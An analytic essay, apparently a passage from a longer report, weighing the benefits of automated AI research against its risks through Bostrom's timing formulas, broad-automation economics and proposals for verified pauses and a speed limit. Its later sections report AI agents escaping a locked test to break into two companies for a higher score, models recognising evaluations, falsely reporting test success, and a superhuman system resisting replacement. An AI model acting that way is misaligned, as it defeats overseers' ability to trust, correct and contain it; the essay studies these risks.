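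Partly automated research therefore already seems to bring benefits, at least in mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. But Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

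Even if Yudkowsky is right, the conclusion doesn't carry over easily to medicine, where tests are slow and their results uncertain. Volunteers checked the Riemann proof in a day, while the phase 3 trial of the lung drug rentosertib will take about three years. A failed proof also wastes little and harms nobody, so an AI can keep trying even if nearly every attempt is wrong.

Mathematicians had also written down most of what the proof needed. Torres cites a number theorist who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But an AI that reads everything written about Alzheimer's disease may still lack a crucial fact because nobody has done the experiment.

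Understanding a result can take longer than finding it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, and it still depends on thirteen statements it doesn't prove. Mathematicians can trust the proof in the meantime because a computer has checked it. A doctor with an equally obscure argument for a new drug would have to test the drug on patients.

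### The case for broad automation

Another challenge to the fifth premise is that most of AI's benefits may not come from research. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 Epoch AI article, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will do more for the economy by taking over ordinary work than by automating research.

They start with the growth in what an American worker produces per hour, about 1.9% a year since 1988. Research by private firms contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this, and they estimate that public research added about as much:

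(0.2 + 0.2) / 1.9 ≈ 21%

About half of the growth came from capital, meaning more and better equipment per worker. The rest came from things like better management and learning on the job. Firms spend about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private research. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so Erdil and Barnett think automating labour in general would be worth much more than automating research.

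They also think research will be hard to automate fully. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do, such as preparing tissue samples and writing grant applications, and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. They argue that by the time AI can do all 14, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI research is an exception. It mostly happens on computers, and its results could speed up further research, but researchers need chips for experiments. In American manufacturing, labour can only partly replace capital. Erdil and Barnett calculate that if researchers' labour were no better at replacing chips, a software-only acceleration would fade before AI became ten times as efficient.

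The growth figures count new equipment as capital even when research made it possible. A hospital that buys a body scanner adds to its capital, but somebody had to invent the scanner first. Research may therefore be responsible for much more than a fifth of long-run growth. Economic output is also a poor measure of what people want from medicine. A cheap pill that prevented Alzheimer's disease might add little to the economy, or even shrink the part that provides care, and still be worth more to families than a large rise in income.

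Critics also reply that AI research could be automated early even if other research is not. Its staff are very expensive, failed attempts do little damage, few laws require a person to do the work, and AI companies understand this work better than any other kind. Events since 2025 favour this reply. Use of AI at OpenAI grew much faster in research than in customer support or the legal department. METR now attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, whereas Erdil and Barnett had argued that earlier automation of research tasks brought only marginal gains.

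Their argument is stronger for the later stages of these problems. New drugs have to go through trials and clean power plants have to be built, so AI that recruits patients, handles permits or operates building machines might help more than another source of ideas. But AI can't yet do much of this work either. Somebody has to build AI that can, and self-improving AI might build it sooner. Deciding that AI should automate a broad range of work therefore doesn't settle how much of AI's own development people should automate.

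### What full recursion could add

Full recursion could bring the same benefits sooner or at lower cost, or bring benefits that AI developed under human direction never could. Speed is the most plausible gain, because AI's help already seems to have accelerated progress. Suppose that AI able to find a drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease arrives in 2030 with recursion and in 2040 without it, and that the trial to prove the drug works takes ten years either way. Patients would then get the drug in 2040 instead of 2050. The long trial makes the speedup smaller relative to the whole process, but patients still get the drug ten years sooner. If the search also needs data that will take until 2040 to collect, though, they would have to wait until 2050 even with recursion.

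Lower costs matter most for problems that few people pay to solve. A company may ignore a disease with 500 patients if finding a treatment takes fifty researchers, but might pursue it if the search takes a few thousand dollars' worth of agent time. It would still have to pay for the trial. Competition and better methods are making AI cheaper anyway, so only the additional fall in price can be credited to self-improvement.

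There is no direct evidence that self-improving AI would gain abilities that AI built under human direction could not. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a reason to be wary of claims about what AI built under human direction cannot do. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Human direction could still become a limit later, if people can no longer understand AI research well enough to guide it.

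A laboratory could learn more by starting two research programmes with the same model and the same chips. People would choose the directions in one, while AI would make every decision in the other. Researchers would then compare the resulting models on tests that neither programme had used.

| Result | What recursion adds |
|---|---|
| Both programmes reach the same scores, but the autonomous one gets there first | Speed |
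| Both reach the same scores at the same time, but the autonomous one spends less | Lower cost |
| The human-directed programme stops improving and the autonomous one continues | New abilities |

The tests would have to include work outside mathematics and coding, such as predicting the results of unpublished laboratory experiments. Otherwise the autonomous programme might score higher by improving only at problems that a computer can check. The last result in the table would be the hardest to establish. A human-directed programme that stalls for a year may start progressing again when its researchers have another good idea. A laboratory could easily afford such a comparison only on small models, where both programmes might end before reaching a real limit.

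## Whether the benefits justify building self-improving AI

If full recursion mainly brings cures and other benefits sooner, whether the gains outweigh the risks, as the sixth premise claims, depends on how much danger people should accept to save time. On a simple count of lives, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by just under one percentage point. Nobody knows whether waiting a year would reduce the risk that much, and a slowdown at one company might only let a less careful one take the lead.

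Jeff Clune has thought about these risks for over a decade and co-authored a paper in *Science* that called on humanity to prioritise AI safety. Clune still gives three reasons for working on self-improving AI:

1. The benefits are likely to outweigh the risks.
2. Humanity will build self-improving AI anyway, so people who care about safety should help to build it.
3. Self-improving methods can make AI development safer.

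The second reason can persuade people who reject the first. Someone who wishes nobody would build self-improving AI may still help build it to limit the damage. The third reason supports the other two, because methods that lower the risk improve the balance of benefits against risks and give careful builders something useful to contribute.

### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, or 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that decisions about AI have to count these deaths too. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that is fatal if untreated, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. The patient may die on the operating table but is also in danger every day without the operation.

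His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

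This is true for any x below about 97%, but that threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If better medicine added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33%. It also falls if people care less about the distant future than about the next few decades. With a discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, the same comparison gives a threshold of about 44%.

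The more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later, when safety research may have lowered the risk, rather than between now and never. Suppose the world has 8.2 billion people, a successful launch would end the 62 million deaths a year, and a launch today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone.

| Choice | Deaths while waiting (millions) | Expected deaths from catastrophe (millions) | Total (millions) |
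|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now, at 20% risk | 0 | 1,640 | 1,640 |
| Wait five years, risk falls to 18% | 310 | 1,476 | 1,786 |
| Wait five years, risk falls to 15% | 310 | 1,230 | 1,540 |

Waiting saves lives in the last row but not in the one above it. To break even, each year of delay has to lower the risk by:

62 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.76 percentage points

The example probably overstates how many deaths waiting would cause, because it assumes that nothing else would prevent them. If AI that people still direct can find many of the same cures, fewer people will die during the delay. Bostrom accepts this point and calculates that, if researchers were about to slow age-related decline by 90%, waiting 50 years would cause no more deaths than waiting less than ten years does today.

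### How long to wait

Bostrom also gives a formula for the delay that maximises the expected years of life of people alive today:

best delay = (1 / r) × ln( p (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) )

Here p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety research lowers that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are a person's yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the result is zero or less, launching immediately is best. The table applies the formula to several cases.

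| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | No delay | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The percentages in the top row are shares of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall reduces a 20% risk to 18%. Long delays make sense only when safety research moves at an intermediate speed. If it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths during the delay, and if it is very fast, most of the reduction comes within the first year or two.

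Under the formula, launching can be the best choice even when the risk is high. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is as soon as it reaches about 19%, because waiting another year would then lose more to ordinary deaths than it would save by reducing the risk. Many people would refuse a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, whatever the average gain in lifespan. In a later version, Bostrom allows for some risk aversion, which lengthens the delays but doesn't change the general pattern.

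Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test the system itself. He advises reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. This advice is harder to follow if the system can improve itself. Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that the time between human-level and far superhuman AI could be very short, which would leave little time for the pause Bostrom values most.

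Bostrom's reasoning would favour an earlier launch for a 58-year-old than for a 20-year-old. The mathematician Olle Häggström is 58, but in *Full speed ahead* he calls such arguments for speed abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. The two disagree partly about the size of the risk, which no formula can determine.

### Whether future generations count

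Bostrom's calculation takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts the loss of everyone who would otherwise have been born, so on that view human extinction is far worse than 8.2 billion deaths.

Suppose that a catastrophe would also prevent 100 billion future lives, roughly the number of births in the next 750 years at today's rate. A year of delay then breaks even if it lowers the risk by:

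62 million / 108.2 billion ≈ 0.06 percentage points

This is about a thirteenth of the earlier figure, and a longer future would make it even smaller. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom showed that very long delays can be best on this view if they make extinction less likely. He left the impersonal view out of the 2026 paper, and wrote in a LessWrong discussion, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct.

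Even on the impersonal view, waiting is risky, because a war or an engineered pandemic could end civilisation in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs that danger against the danger from AI. If other threats have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety research would raise the chance of a successful launch by more than about 0.1%. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few per cent. People who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk, so a better safety technique might simply persuade them to launch sooner.

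Someone can favour delay without valuing distant centuries, since a reduction of five points over five years was enough in the first example. Concern for future generations affects the decision most when waiting would lower the risk only slightly.

### Who would share in the benefits

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off supports an early launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from it and less to lose. This argument holds only if they receive the treatments. For someone who never gets them, the condition becomes (1 − x) × 40 > 40, which is false for any risk above zero. Everyone would share the risk of extinction, but access to the cures would depend on prices, governments and the companies that own the technology.

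Bostrom excludes this question from his paper. Clune writes that people will need to "completely rethink resource allocation" so that the least well-off benefit, but does not propose how. OpenAI expects automated research to make advanced AI cheaper. That would help, but cheaper drug design would not pay for the clinics that treat patients. Anthropic has made more specific proposals for the United States, including capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger social safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). These would mostly help Americans, whose country already leads in AI.

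The same technology could also concentrate power. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, warns that a few people with a large computer may soon be able to do what once took thousands of experts. Anthropic mentions surveillance of whole populations and propaganda tailored to each person, both of which would be possible even if people still directed AI research. A government that no longer needs many soldiers, officials or taxpayers would also have less reason to share the gains. Who benefits therefore depends partly on who controls the AI, and economic policy alone may not determine it.

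### "Someone will build it anyway"

Clune's second reason combines a forecast that people will build self-improving AI with a claim that a particular person makes the outcome better by taking part. The forecast could be true even if the second claim is false, for example if the person mainly makes everything happen two years sooner, leaving less time for safety research.

A careful person's effect on the field depends largely on what would happen without them. A researcher who takes an existing job at a laboratory may fill a place that would otherwise go to someone equally skilled but less careful, and so improve safety without changing the pace. The founder of a new company adds another competitor, attracts more investment and gives the others a reason to hurry. Clune is a founder, so the argument holds only if his company's work on safety outweighs its effect on the race.

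Anthropic makes the same argument about itself. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the company calls its work "a calculated bet" and reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, laboratories focused on safety should be at the frontier. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how this is supposed to help other companies' models too. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times.

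He also acknowledges that although this influence is stronger when Anthropic leads the field, leading speeds the field up. He believes the company's record shows the strategy has worked. An outsider can't easily check this, because nobody can observe how fast or how safely AI would have developed without Anthropic.

The forecast is also open to dispute. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because technologies develop in whichever direction is profitable, and regulation can change which direction that is. Anthropic, too, writes that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable. Believing that it is inevitable can help bring it about. For example, if five companies each continue only because they expect the other four to, all five will continue, even if they would all rather stop.

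Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma, the standard term for when each side does better by continuing, no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped. The usual solution is an agreement that lets each side check that the other is complying.

### What a verified slowdown would need

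According to Anthropic, an agreement to pause would require several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Verification is the hardest part of an agreement to slow down or pause AI development. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and it uses chips with many other uses. Any developer that continued in secret could take the lead. The United States and the Soviet Union verified each other's compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but Anthropic points out that the methods and trust behind such agreements took decades to build. The company expects it would slow down or pause if a reliable verification system existed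 and other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as stopping. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, its researchers soon moved most of the idle chips to other models. A ban on large training runs could likewise leave researchers free to spend a year using small ones to find better methods. Bostrom warns that AI might then advance explosively when the pause ended. He adds that a pause could also backfire by pushing work to less cooperative countries or to the military, or by becoming a permanent ban.

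A smaller agreement might be easier to reach. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirm that their biggest AI data centres are idle. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, would start with rules inside the United States. In response to the usual objection that China would win, they argue that slower American progress would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and fewer secrets to steal. This is plausible while Chinese developers are behind, but less so if they catch up.

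In a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), lawmakers also called on all frontier laboratories to immediately negotiate a joint framework for pacing AI, without waiting for a treaty, and to let third parties verify it.

### Automated research as a way to make AI safer

Clune's third reason is that the methods behind self-improving AI can also find and fix its faults. In Rainbow Teaming, one of several such methods Clune has worked on, an AI system generates many different prompts designed to make a model misbehave, so that developers can train the model not to. A person might think of a few dozen such prompts in a day, while an automated system can try thousands.

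OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research. Pachocki adds that past progress on safety has depended on general progress in AI. Training models on people's preferences made early chatbots better behaved, and reasoning models let developers monitor the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. On this view, holding back capabilities to wait for safety research would slow the safety research too.

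Lermen's main reply is that automation will help capability research more than alignment research, because capabilities are easier to score. The imaginary budget team can count how many sums its model gets wrong, and an agent can run hundreds of experiments to lower that number. But the team has no comparable score for whether the model would admit a mistake that nobody would otherwise check for. Researchers also disagree about what some alignment goals mean, such as how a model should act when two people it serves give it conflicting instructions.

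Suppose automation makes a laboratory's capability research four times as fast and its alignment research twice as fast. In one year, the laboratory then makes what used to be four years of progress on capabilities and two on alignment. If the two had kept pace before, alignment now falls two years further behind every year, even though alignment research is also faster than it was.

A laboratory could respond by giving more agents and chips to alignment. This works for problems whose solutions can be scored, such as the weak-supervision problem on which Anthropic's agents did far better than its human researchers. It works less well for the problems Lermen has in mind, where a thousand agents might produce a thousand proposals that nobody knows how to rank. Pachocki agrees that current training methods improve easy-to-measure abilities faster than others.

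Even a good score can mislead if the model recognises the test. Lermen cites Anthropic's own tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model's internal activity showed signs in 29% of transcripts that it recognised the test, though it mentioned this in only about 1%. When the researchers suppressed this signal, misaligned behaviour increased modestly, which suggests that the ordinary test results made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

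Another problem is that automated researchers could produce far more work than people can check. Lermen estimates that 10,000 of them could produce about a trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. A thousand people reading full-time could get through about 100 million words a day, or roughly one part in 10,000. If the number of automated researchers grew with the world's computing capacity, that share would fall to about one part in a million within four years.

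Overseers don't need to read everything. They could check a random sample and have another AI summarise the rest. But the summaries would only be as reliable as the AI that writes them, and building an AI trustworthy enough for this job is itself an unsolved alignment problem.

Pachocki's strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful AI to protect them against other people's AI. Kahn calls this circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument isn't strictly circular if somebody else is going to build dangerous systems anyway, but then it depends on the forecast in Clune's second reason. The need for better cyber defence also doesn't by itself justify full recursion, since Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws without being able to build its own successor.

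### How a fault could pass to the next model

Today's models occasionally misbehave, and Anthropic worries that these faults could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. A model could pass on a fault in the same way it passes on an improvement. Suppose a model has learned to report success when a test has failed to run. If it writes the next model's practice tasks and grades the answers, it may reward that model for doing the same. If it also writes the safety tests, those tests may miss the habit.

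Whether the fault grows depends on how strongly each generation passes it on and how much of it the developers' checks remove:

next generation's fault rate = current fault rate × a × (1 − c)

Here a is the factor by which building each new generation would multiply the fault's rate without checks, and c is the share that checks remove. Suppose the fault affects one action in a thousand and a is 3. If checks remove half of it, the rate grows by half in each generation and reaches about 58 in a thousand after ten. If they remove 80%, the rate falls to about six in a million after ten generations.

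The same loop could therefore make models steadily safer or steadily more dangerous. Anthropic considers both possible. Its models might become aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to halt their own development if they can't find any. However, c may fall over time as models get better at recognising tests and write more of the tests themselves. Developers could guard against this by keeping some checks that no model helped design, but people would then have to design those checks for systems they understand less and less.

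With today's models, a developer who finds a fault can go back to an earlier version, retrain the model or stop. Lermen argues that developers may be unable to do any of these with a strongly superhuman system, which could hide its intentions and prevent people from replacing it. This changes how the benefits compare with the risks, because researchers can try again after a drug fails but may get no second attempt after a failure of this kind.

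In July 2026, in a mild preview of what could go wrong, OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. People noticed and stopped them. Pachocki notes that the agents did not try to manipulate people but ignored other boundaries that OpenAI had taught them in different settings.

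### Where the builders stand

People building these systems are among those asking for limits. Lermen cites interviews with 25 leading AI researchers, 20 of whom named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. A week after OpenAI disclosed the July break-ins, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that the letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, including Dario Amodei. A day later it had more than 1,200.

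The letter's signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a slowdown now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to use if one ever becomes necessary. People who disagree about the present danger could therefore sign the same letter.

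OpenAI went further in September, conceding that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and could not assume safety would keep pace with capabilities. On the same day, Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety rules, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. After the July incident, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

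Yet OpenAI also directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, because Pachocki considers this the only way to stay at the frontier. His position is consistent if the company can do more good at the frontier than behind it, but each company in a prisoner's dilemma would reason the same way.

### Amodei's speed limit and Sacks's objection

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and government power over the pace of frontier AI. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The government might also be able to block training or releases.

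A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations of models a year, and a 60-day wait about six, even if AI could build each new model in an afternoon. The wait slows the feedback loop and gives people time to test each model before it influences the next. But a company could respond by making a larger advance with each generation, which is why Amodei combines the wait with tests and outside evaluators.

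Amodei considers a general pause in AI development both impossible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes that people can build it safely. He also argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI. This is a fair criticism of calculations that treat the risk as fixed, but it makes the quality of the safeguards even more important.

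David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The charge is partly fair, because large companies can afford audits that might ruin a small competitor. It applies less well to the speed limit, because a delay most hurts the company whose new model would help most in building the next one, and at present that may well be Anthropic.

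Karpf is also suspicious of Amodei's role, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and points out that Anthropic was winning that race while preparing to sell shares to the public. He therefore wants Amodei to have less power and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Amodei's stake in the outcome is a reason for others to write and enforce the rules, but it does not show that the rules would be bad.

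Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, reports that Sacks had raised a different objection in September, that companies that want to slow down don't need the government's permission. Two have done so on a small scale. OpenAI had its two-week pause, and Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*. But a 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year. A company that waited 90 days on its own would give its competitors a three-month advantage each time, so the longer wait is much harder to sustain without a law or a verified agreement.
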